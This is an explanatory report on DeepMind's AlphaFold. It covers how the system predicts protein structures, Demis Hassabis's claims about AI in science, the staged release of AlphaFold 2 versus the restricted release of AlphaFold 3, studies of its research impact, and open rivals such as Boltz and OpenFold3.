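# Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and the openness of AlphaFold

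## What is AlphaFold, and what does Hassabis say AI can do for science?

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, built it. In 2020 its second version, AlphaFold 2, largely solved a problem that biologists had worked on for fifty years. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026, shared a Nobel Prize for the system with his colleague John Jumper. He sees AlphaFold as the first proof that AI can become a general tool for scientific discovery. DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away but released its successors on more restrictive terms, so the system also comes up in debates about how open a company's science can be.

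### Proteins and the cost of measuring them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds, and a gene specifies their order. Most chains fold into a compact shape almost as soon as the cell has made them. Proteins digest food, carry oxygen and fight infection, and what each protein can do depends heavily on its shape. An enzyme, for instance, speeds up a chemical reaction because its surface has a pocket that fits a particular molecule. Many drugs work by blocking such a pocket. A researcher who knows a protein's shape can investigate where a drug might bind, or why a mutation causes disease.

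The order of the amino acids is easy to read from the gene, but the protein's shape is much harder to determine. In X-ray crystallography, the oldest of the main methods, researchers have to get the protein to form a crystal, fire X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. Some proteins never form a usable crystal. Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Structural biologists deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis said it held about 170,000 structures after decades of work; in interviews he says 150,000. Biologists by then knew the sequences of some 200 million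 proteins, so experiments had supplied less than one structure for every thousand of them.

### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts with the sequence, written as a string of letters. The program searches genetic databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up position by position.

This comparison reveals a surprising amount about a protein's shape. Two amino acids can be far apart along the chain but side by side in the folded protein. If a mutation replaces one with a bulkier amino acid, the protein may stop working unless the other is replaced with a smaller one. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, so positions that change together across many species probably touch.

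A neural network then processes the alignment together with a table that holds its current estimate of how the two amino acids in every pair are positioned relative to each other. Over dozens of layers, the network uses the alignment to update the table and the table to update the alignment. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so DeepMind designed the network to use the entries for such triangles to correct one another. Hassabis calls the result a hybrid system because the designers built evolutionary and physical constraints into a network that still learns from data.

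Another part of the network turns the table into a 3D model. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, shifts and rotates the pieces into place, and adds the atoms that stick out from the chain. The system then feeds the result back through the whole network several times, improving the model on each pass.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 usually means the local structure is close to what an experiment would show. A stretch that scores below 50 may have no fixed shape, so biologists should not draw conclusions from the shape displayed. Without the scores, they could not tell guesses from near-measurements by looking at the structure. Hassabis told a Stanford audience, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), that biologists very much need to know which parts of a prediction have high confidence scores.

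The evidence that AlphaFold works came from a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years since 1994, CASP has given competing teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly what share of the amino acids a prediction puts in the right place, averaged over several margins of error. Scores had barely risen for a decade when the first AlphaFold won in 2018, and Kohli concedes that even that version was too inaccurate to be scientifically useful. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4. Researchers in the field regard about 90 as comparable with experimental results. The median was 87 on the hardest group of proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy from.

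The organisers declared the problem solved, which was fair for single proteins. However, Hassabis often uses the name "protein folding", which slightly overstates what the system does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the chain's final shape but not how it folds into that shape, and it gives a single static structure for a molecule that may move and change shape as it works. Kohli lists these movements among the open questions.

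The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", which means inventing proteins that do not exist in nature. Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", according to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science. The two each received a quarter of the prize.

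### The "ultimate tool"

Hassabis gives his fullest account of what AlphaFold means for the rest of science in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*. The interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google. Hassabis says that as a child he was preoccupied with the largest questions in physics, such as what time and gravity are, and that he came to see AI as the way to make progress on them.

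Hassabis thinks only some problems are ready for AI. With present techniques, he looks for three features. The problem should amount to a search through more combinations than anyone could try. There should be enough data to learn how that space of combinations is laid out, or a simulator that can produce more data, and ideally both. There should also be a clear objective, some quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game.

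Hassabis uses an estimate that an average protein could take about 10^300 different shapes. Checking them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds. This is known as Levinthal's paradox. Hassabis concludes from it that the space of possible shapes must have some structure that guides the protein chain towards its final form. If so, a neural network might be able to learn that structure.

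The roughly 150,000 known protein structures were barely enough data for machine learning, and Hassabis recalled at Stanford that most people expected to wait another ten or twenty years for enough data and the right algorithms. He points to free energy as the objective. According to a hypothesis that the chemist Christian Anfinsen put forward in his 1972 Nobel lecture, a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy.

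The theory fits AlphaFold 2 less neatly on this last point. DeepMind trained the network to reproduce the structures in the PDB, and it calculates no free energy. Kohli's description of the goal, accuracy at the level of atoms, is closer to what the training rewarded. The word "search" also fits AlphaFold less well than it fits AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because AlphaGo examined sequences of possible moves, whereas AlphaFold 2 refines a single draft structure. The three conditions describe well why proteins were a promising problem, but they are a looser guide to how the solution works. They can also make the second condition look like a detail, although other people had spent decades and a great deal of public money meeting it.

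In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis went further and conjectured that an ordinary, non-quantum computer running a learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that natural things, such as proteins and planetary orbits, have survived some process of selection, and that whatever survives tends to have a regularity that a network can learn. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network then produces answers quickly. AlphaFold supports the conjecture for proteins that evolution has already shaped, which are the ones with related proteins to compare. Two successes, one of them in a board game, are weak evidence for a claim about all of nature. Hassabis also suspects that some problems will remain impractical for ordinary computers.

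Among the problems that qualify, he prefers what he calls "root node" problems. He pictures knowledge as a tree in which certain nodes, once solved, open up whole branches of further research. Protein structure was one because both drug discovery and the study of disease depend on it. He also lists fusion energy and new materials. Kohli further requires that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve the problem within ten years.

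Hassabis's most ambitious goal is the virtual cell, a simulation good enough that biologists could run experiments on it and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. He describes a series of steps, starting with AlphaFold 2, which predicted the static structures of single proteins. AlphaFold 3, its 2024 successor, predicts how pairs of molecules fit together. The next step might be to simulate a pathway, in which many molecules act on one another in turn, then a yeast cell, and eventually a whole organism.

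Hassabis's own three conditions suggest why modelling cells will be hard. The space of possibilities is large enough, but cells have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. The biologist Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate whom Hassabis calls his mentor in biology, said at a Royal Society event in June that biologists have collected much of their data in inconsistent ways, and that someone has to find methods of connecting the different kinds (*AI and science with Demis Hassabis*, 2026). It is also unclear what single quantity a model of a cell should maximise. Nurse and Hassabis have discussed virtual cells for thirty years. Nurse said they had not got very far, though he expected that to change soon.

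### Hypotheses, conjectures and the Riemann proof

In the *Daedalus* interview, Hassabis says that for "the next decade or so" AI will do number crunching, pattern matching and low-level coding or engineering, while human experts will come up with the conjectures and hypotheses. He says the tools might make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, he says, the systems may become more like collaborators.

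He was less modest about AI elsewhere around the same time. On 11 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his view that AI models had "crossed the watershed moment" and could now usefully assist high-level research. Five days later, in *AI is transforming science*, Manyika and Hassabis (2026) credited Google's AI co-scientist with generating novel hypotheses. They added that it had independently proposed hypotheses that had taken researchers years to develop, one on new uses for existing drugs and another on how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Kohli's essay, in the same issue of *Daedalus* as the interview, also describes AI as proposing and evaluating novel hypotheses. Read literally, these statements contradict the interview.

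One can reconcile them by distinguishing between choosing a question and proposing an answer. A scientist who asks the co-scientist how a resistance gene spreads has already decided that the question is worth asking. Hassabis seems to think along these lines. The day after the article appeared, he told an audience at the IISc that finding the right question and forming one's own hypothesis take "taste", which is probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic. That position is defensible, but it concedes much of what he had reserved for people in the interview. The co-scientist results are also limited, because arriving at an idea that a laboratory already holds is a sign of competence but does not advance biology.

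Hassabis says in the interview that today's AI systems lack "true creativity". In mathematics, he says, solving a difficult problem is impressive, but coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder. He also proposes a physics test, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says today's systems clearly would not.

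The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and nobody could prove it until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

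Strictly speaking, this does not refute Hassabis's claim about creativity, because a human posed the question 167 years ago, and a human and a machine answered it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a survey of that month's results, also finds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the distinction. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he describes a colleague who argued, within a week of the news, that AI cannot be creative because it has never come up with a question of that calibre, and he calls this moving the goalposts. That charge does not apply to Hassabis, who set the same standard before the proof existed.

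His description of AI's tasks has held up less well. In the year the interview appeared, AI made a crucial suggestion in the proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, which goes beyond number crunching and low-level engineering. He had allowed a decade or so. The suggestion also makes it harder to separate posing conjectures from proving them, because anyone who attacks a hard theorem has to guess at smaller statements that might be true and might help, and each guess is a minor conjecture. The same survey lists a candidate framework for quantum gravity among the month's AI-assisted work. That is closer to the Einstein trial, although no program like Lean can certify that a theory describes the world.

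Hassabis's opinion of existing systems barely changed in the first half of 2026. At the Royal Society in June he repeated that choosing the right problem is much harder than solving it, and that current AI cannot make that choice. His forecasts are less consistent. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and explicitly includes the ability to produce a useful new conjecture. In June he thought AGI was "only a few years out". If he is right, machines will be producing conjectures well before the end of the decade in which he expects humans to supply the hypotheses. The two forecasts already conflicted in February, when he told the IISc audience that a system able to pass the Einstein trial was a few years away.

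By the autumn he was stressing a different point. Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast conversation published five days before the Riemann proof, reports him as saying that AI can improve itself in mathematics, code and games because these fields have relatively clear ways to check an answer. This is his third condition again, the clear objective, and it explains the events of November better than his remarks on creativity do. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no comparable tool can check whether a question is worth asking, which mathematicians often take decades to find out.

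## What did DeepMind make free, and what came of it?

When AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 at the end of 2020, people outside DeepMind could use it only by arrangement. Less than two years later, anyone with a web browser could look up its prediction for almost every catalogued protein, and a drug company could run the software on the same terms as a university. DeepMind opened the system in stages, because a system like this has several parts that a company can release or keep.

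### Paper, code, weights and predictions

A scientific paper explains how the system works, so others can try to build it themselves. The code saves them that work, but it cannot predict anything without the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training. A laboratory with the code, the weights and suitable hardware can run AlphaFold on any sequence. The predictions are the finished structures, which biologists can use without running the system.

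| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Release date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Paper in *Nature* | 15 July 2021 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Code | 15 July 2021 | Apache 2.0 |
| Weights | 15 July 2021 | CC BY-NC 4.0 at first; CC BY 4.0 by the end of January 2022 |
| Predictions | From 22 July 2021 | CC BY 4.0 |

Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 are standard licences that let anyone, including a company, copy, change and sell the material as long as they credit its source. NC stands for "non-commercial".

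On the day of the release, Kahn (2021) wrongly reported in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* that outside scientists would have to train the network themselves. DeepMind's early instructions for the software include a script that downloads the weights of ten trained models, including the five it used at CASP14. But the original terms did limit companies. Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, a line-by-line record of the later change to the terms, shows that they were non-commercial. For about six months, a drug company could study and rewrite the code but would have had to train its own weights before using the system commercially.

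DeepMind then dropped the restriction. The software's change log, Google DeepMind's *Releases*, lists the new licence under version 2.1.2, with the weights unchanged. Institut Pasteur's copy of the project dates that version to 28 January 2022. The log gives no reason for the new licence.

### Why DeepMind gave it away

At CASP14 DeepMind briefly presented AlphaFold 2, promised to publish a fuller paper and share the software, and said little else. *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, Portside's republication of a *Nature* news story, quotes David Baker recalling "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics. Baker, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper, wondered how anyone could keep working on a problem that somebody else had solved without explaining the method. His colleague Minkyung Baek said she felt she had lost her job.

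Baek, Baker and their colleagues rebuilt what they could from the presentation. Their system, RoseTTAFold, performed nearly as well as AlphaFold 2, and in June 2021 they put it on a public server where a biologist could paste in a sequence and get back a structure. By mid-July, about 500 people had submitted more than 5,000 proteins. The Institute for Protein Design (2021), Baker's research centre, thanked public and private funders, including the US National Science Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and Microsoft. *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper on 15 July, the same day that *Nature* published DeepMind's. On publication, the university's press office pointed out in UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* that its team, "unlike DeepMind", had already made its method free.

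Before RoseTTAFold existed, DeepMind had already promised to publish, so RoseTTAFold cannot explain that decision. It may have affected the timing, since a company that has promised to share a tool looks worse each week that a free rival is available. The shared publication date is consistent with a race, but it could also mean that two journals coordinated a pair of related papers, so the evidence for a race is circumstantial.

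Hassabis gave his own reasons when DeepMind released the first predictions a week later. *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the company first considered a website where researchers would submit sequences one at a time. Its engineers then made the system much faster. Jumper said the public version was about 16 times as fast as the one used at CASP14, and Hassabis said the company realised it could predict everything and publish the results, which would have the broadest impact. Kahn suggested that DeepMind was giving up an incalculable amount of money. Hassabis replied that the company did not see it that way: "We are first and foremost scientists."

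DeepMind could take that view because Alphabet was covering its losses of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hassabis did not rule out commercial work with drug companies later. When asked whether Alphabet's other life-science businesses had seen the predictions early, he said that was confidential.

Paul Nurse told Kahn that because DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on public databases, it was only appropriate to give the predictions back to the whole scientific community. Hassabis treated free release as a choice that served DeepMind's mission, while Nurse's argument comes closer to making it an obligation and would also apply to any later system trained on the same data.

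### The AlphaFold Database

The predictions went into the AlphaFold Database, which DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened on 22 July 2021. It started with about 365,000 structures, covering nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms, such as the mouse and the malaria parasite. AlphaFold had produced them in about 48 hours.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) says that experiments had resolved 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and that about a quarter of human proteins had no experimental data. Reports at the time, including Kahn's, put this less carefully, saying that experiments had determined the structures of 17% of human proteins.

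The database then gained another 560,000 structures in December 2021 and grew to more than 200 million in July 2022, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). DeepMind left out viruses, for safety reasons according to Hill and Stein, but outside groups have since filled much of that gap. The database's home page now credits three collections of viral protein structures to other research teams.

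On 7 October 2025, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI renewed their agreement and updated the AlphaFold database to match the latest catalogue of protein sequences. EMBL, the European laboratory that includes EMBL-EBI, says the update added isoforms, which are variants of the same protein. Researchers can also download the alignments of related sequences behind each prediction.

A larger change came on 16 March 2026, when the database began to include protein complexes. Many proteins work only when joined to others, so the structure of a single chain may not show how they work. The partners had calculated about 30 million complexes, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. They added 1.7 million high-confidence predictions to the database and offered another 18 million lower-confidence ones for bulk download. All of these are homodimers, pairs of identical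 proteins. The partners are still checking the pairs of different proteins, which include many of the interactions that biologists most want to understand.

DeepMind's partners did most of this work. The chip company NVIDIA and Martin Steinegger's laboratory at Seoul National University developed the method, starting from AlphaFold, and NVIDIA supplied the computing infrastructure. EMBL-EBI brought the partners together and, with DeepMind, added the results to the database.

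EMBL-EBI, which is publicly funded, hosts and maintains the collection, while DeepMind used its own computing power for the original predictions. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 describe what each partner contributed but give no budget, so it is hard to tell how taxpayers and companies split the cost. Users pay nothing, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI state on the home page that the data are open to academic and commercial use. A drug company may search the database for targets, alter the structures or build them into a product it sells. It only has to credit the source and does not have to share what it finds.

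### What free predictions save a small laboratory

EMBL estimates that recreating the complexes would take around 17 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks. A university laboratory running eight GPUs day and night would need about 240 years.

Few laboratories want all the complexes, though, and the average complex takes less than an hour of GPU time to predict. A group interested in a single complex could predict it in an afternoon if it had the equipment and someone to set up the software. Those requirements are still an obstacle for some groups. DeepMind's early instructions describe a test machine with a high-end GPU, 85 gigabytes of memory and three terabytes of disk for the genetic databases.

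The database saves much more work when a question involves many proteins at once. Suppose a small group finds that a protein in one parasite pairs up with a copy of itself, and wants to know which other pathogens have a pair of similar shape. The group can use the database to start comparing straight away, instead of first having to predict many thousands of complexes itself.

A single structure can still be very useful when experiments have failed. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit and early partner of DeepMind, had a molecule that killed the parasite behind leishmaniasis, but its researchers could not image the protein they thought the molecule acted on. Ben Perry of the initiative told Kahn that AlphaFold's structure in effect allowed them to begin a new drug discovery project.

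### Who uses it

Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that over 3 million people in more than 190 countries have used the database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. By March 2026, EMBL put the total at 3.4 million. Both counts come from the organisations behind the database. DeepMind calls these people "researchers", but EMBL calls them "users", which also includes students and people who are merely curious.

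In the same article, DeepMind says that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims at understanding disease. That is hard to reconcile with the study it cites elsewhere as evidence of AlphaFold's impact. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, classed as disease-related 9.4% of the papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8% of those linked to it through other papers. The share for structural biology in general was about 24%. DeepMind may be using a broader definition of disease research, but it does not give one.

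### Did AlphaFold change research?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work at the Innovation Growth Lab, which was commissioned to carry out the study. In *Impacts of AI in Science*, the lab acknowledges DeepMind's support and says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

The study used about 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and traced citations from three core AlphaFold papers to see who had built on the system. The comparison group was ordinary research in structural biology. The same analysis was run on other recent advances in the field, some using AI and some not, to check whether AlphaFold stood out from other good new methods. For individual researchers, the study matched people whose records were similar before adoption.

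Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures to the PDB at a rate 45% to 49% above the baseline, a bigger difference than for the other advances. Their structures also tended to be less like known ones, though this was measured less precisely. DeepMind's summary combines these two findings into an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the increase applies to all experimental structures, not just novel ones.

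Abler or better-funded laboratories may have taken up AlphaFold first, and might have pulled ahead even without it. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the system. Matching on past records helps, but it cannot account for a large grant that a laboratory has just won. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that they cannot establish strict cause and effect.

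Hill and Stein, economists at Northwestern and Berkeley, found that the number of new experimental structures across the whole field had barely changed since 2021. The 45% figure could still be right. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold made those teams 45% more productive, the field's total would have risen by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss. But Hill and Stein's finding does limit the claim, because it shows that AlphaFold has not produced a large increase in the total number of new experimental structures.

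Hill and Stein found a clearer effect on the biologists who use structures. They followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024, comparing those whose structures were already known with those whose structures had never been solved. AlphaFold added little information about the first group and a great deal about the second. After the release, papers about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in the final year. Papers about the two groups had been growing at similar rates beforehand, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between adopters and everyone else.

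Economists disagree about whether experimenters have become more willing to work on novel proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on novel proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold 2 came out, then stopped falling. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of each AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted this well throughout, new structures rose by 41%, but the growth came from further work on already-solved proteins, and first structures did not increase.

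Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Sun and colleagues have to assume that the earlier decline would have continued without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another in the same years, so they would miss any boost that AlphaFold gave to all proteins equally. This difference does not fully explain the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues saw the change mainly among proteins with confident predictions, where Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures. For now, the evidence for an effect on biologists who use structures looks stronger than the evidence for any effect on which structures get measured.

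There is even less evidence about AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in drug discovery, and saw no shift by 2024 towards proteins whose structures had been newly predicted. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this testing unpublished. Hassabis said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that almost every drug company DeepMind had talked to was using AlphaFold. He added that outsiders would probably never know the full impact, because the companies keep their results private.

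### What a prediction cannot replace

Laboratories still spend months and large sums measuring protein structures, even though AlphaFold can predict them. Habit may play a part, as Hill and Stein acknowledge, since the people who do this work have rare skills and often permanent jobs. But there are also good scientific reasons. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and measured structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Such an error in a binding pocket could mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit it.

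The single structure AlphaFold 2 gives is also usually the protein's default state, but biologists often want to know what shape the protein takes when a drug, a metal ion or another protein is attached, or when its surroundings become more acidic. An experimenter can set up those conditions and measure the result. AlphaFold 2 is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. DeepMind reported in its *Nature* paper that accuracy fell substantially when the system had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, as Kahn noted at the time.

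Researchers now use AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. The X-rays that scatter from a crystal do not provide enough information to determine the positions of the atoms, so crystallographers usually begin with the structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. Before 2021, someone had to have measured that similar structure first. Hill and Stein found that by early 2024, more than half of the structures solved this way for proteins without a close measured relative started from an AlphaFold model.

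Even an accurate structure does not show what a protein does. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to learn how sperm and egg recognise each other in zebrafish. Her team knew of an essential egg protein, Bouncer, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-studied protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that binds to Bouncer. They still had to do laboratory experiments, which confirmed it.

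## How did access narrow after AlphaFold 2, and have open models kept up?

Drug designers want to know how a candidate drug fits onto a protein, but AlphaFold 2 predicts only the protein's structure. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded in 2021, built AlphaFold 3 to predict that fit, and released it on much tighter terms than AlphaFold 2. In 2026 Isomorphic kept the next system, IsoDDE, entirely private. Open alternatives now roughly match AlphaFold 3, but none has yet matched the results Isomorphic reports for drug molecules.

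### What AlphaFold 3 adds

AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of complexes containing nearly every type of molecule in the PDB, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). These molecules include proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein). The user enters the protein's sequence and a line of text that encodes the ligand's atoms and bonds.

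AlphaFold 3 keeps AlphaFold 2's table of relationships between pairs but relies much less on the alignment of related sequences. The bigger change is how it builds the 3D model. AlphaFold 2 moved rigid amino acids into place, but a drug molecule contains no amino acids. AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion, the technique behind many AI image generators. In training, the network receives known structures whose atoms have been randomly displaced, and it learns to recover the true positions. It learns local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small displacements and the overall arrangement from large ones. To make a prediction, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and refines it step by step into a structure.

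A diffusion model can also wrongly predict an orderly structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data, because that version represented such stretches as long, loose loops.

The main test for ligands was PoseBusters, a set of 428 measured protein-ligand structures. A prediction passed if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (a little more than the length of a chemical bond) of their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 easily beat Vina, a standard program for fitting ligands into proteins, even though only Vina started from the protein's measured shape.

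### A paper without code

*Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode (a written outline of the algorithms) but without code or weights. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, the AlphaFold Server, which allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes. The server accepted ligands only from a fixed list of biological molecules, so nobody outside the two companies could check one of the paper's central claims, about how well the system handled new drugs.

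Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that researchers were emailing each other within an hour. She and nine others wrote an open letter to *Nature*, titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They pointed out that other scientists had extended AlphaFold 2's open code to design proteins and predict complexes. They wrote that turning the new pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that the limited access to the original would make it hard to confirm that the copy worked as well.

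The letter's signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions. They objected to *Nature* giving the authority of a peer-reviewed paper to work whose level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". They wanted journals to enforce their rules on sharing code with reviewers and readers, whoever the authors were. By the end of May more than 1,000 people had signed.

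Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He had asked repeatedly for the code and never received it. He told GEN he had warned the editors that "publishing the paper without code would be a mistake". He said they then did not give him the revised version to review, though he contacted the journal several times. He said the server would suit a cell biologist looking up one or two interactions, but researchers who develop new methods need to run predictions in bulk.

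DeepMind soon doubled the daily limit to 20, and a later protein-design study, *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, gives the limit as 30. Kohli and Max Jaderberg, then Isomorphic's chief AI officer, also promised to release the model and its weights for academic use within six months.

DeepMind released the code in November 2024. Anyone may download it and use it non-commercially, but only scientists with an academic affiliation can get the weights, and only on request, according to an extract from *Nature*'s news report reproduced by Human Progress. Academics can now predict how a protein binds a new drug candidate, which the server had prevented. A drug company can read the code but cannot use DeepMind's weights to develop a product. *Nature* calls this an open-source version, though open source is usually defined as allowing commercial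 use.

### Commerce or biosecurity?

DeepMind and *Nature* explained the missing code differently. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes Kohli as saying that DeepMind had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said that the journal considers many factors when authors withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She said that it works with authors in such cases on alternatives such as pseudocode, and did not mention Isomorphic.

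Skipper was describing how the journal makes such decisions, and she did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous. According to GEN, Jumper told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. Johnson, a doctoral student who works on protein engineering, could find no statement from DeepMind giving biosecurity as its reason. He also noted that DeepMind had handled such a concern differently with AlphaMissense, a system for studying genetic mutations, by releasing the code and withholding parts of the model.

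The restrictions also fit the commercial explanation better than the safety one. The server blocked drug-like molecules, which are Isomorphic's business, and the later licence excluded companies. A ban on commercial use would do little to stop someone who wanted to make a toxin.

A company can legitimately keep software private to protect its business, but that is not a reason for a journal to waive its rules. *Nature* argued in an editorial that journals should encourage companies to submit their work, because most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that *Nature* was applying a double standard, because it expects academics to provide their code.

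Some readers thought the complaints were overblown. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article calculated that a dozen students could together run about 7,000 free predictions a month. That partly answers the complaint about volume, but the server still didn't let users test new drug molecules or examine the model's weights.

In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts protein-ligand structures by how closely they resemble a model's training data. It contains 2,600 structures, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). Isomorphic Labs itself now says benchmarks have shown that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike those it was trained on. Drug designers often work on such structures, but outsiders could not have tested AlphaFold 3 on them through a server with a fixed list of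 ligands.

### The open successors

Other groups started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its published description almost immediately. The first well-known result was Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in November 2024. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* describes it as the first model open to full commercial use that matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The team released the code, weights and training data under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

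Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 under the same licence. Unlike AlphaFold 3, it also predicts binding affinity, or how tightly a molecule holds on to a protein. A structure shows where a drug sits, but a chemist choosing between candidates also needs to know which ones bind tightly. The established way to calculate this is free-energy perturbation, a physical simulation that needs expert preparation and many hours of GPU time for each prediction. Boltz-2 instead feeds its predicted structure and the network's internal description of the complex into a further module trained on past laboratory measurements. Its developers reported accuracy approaching that of the simulations with far less computation.

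Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, call Boltz-2 the most widely deployed model of its kind but question how much 3D structures contribute to its affinity predictions. Their own model, STORM, uses no 3D structures and instead compares molecules with similar ones that laboratories have already measured. It did better than Boltz-2 on one of four tests and roughly matched it on the other three, while running more than 100,000 times faster. Although Boltz-2's code and weights are free, the team could not exactly reproduce its training because its developers have not released the precise affinity records they used.

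The OpenFold Consortium, in which AlQuraishi's laboratory plays a leading part, developed OpenFold3, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. The consortium's earlier OpenFold was a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers could retrain. AlQuraishi's team used this ability to train it only on proteins made of spirals called alpha helices, and found that it could still roughly predict flat structures called beta sheets. In March 2026 the consortium updated OpenFold3 and released its training data, so that others can repeat or modify the training.

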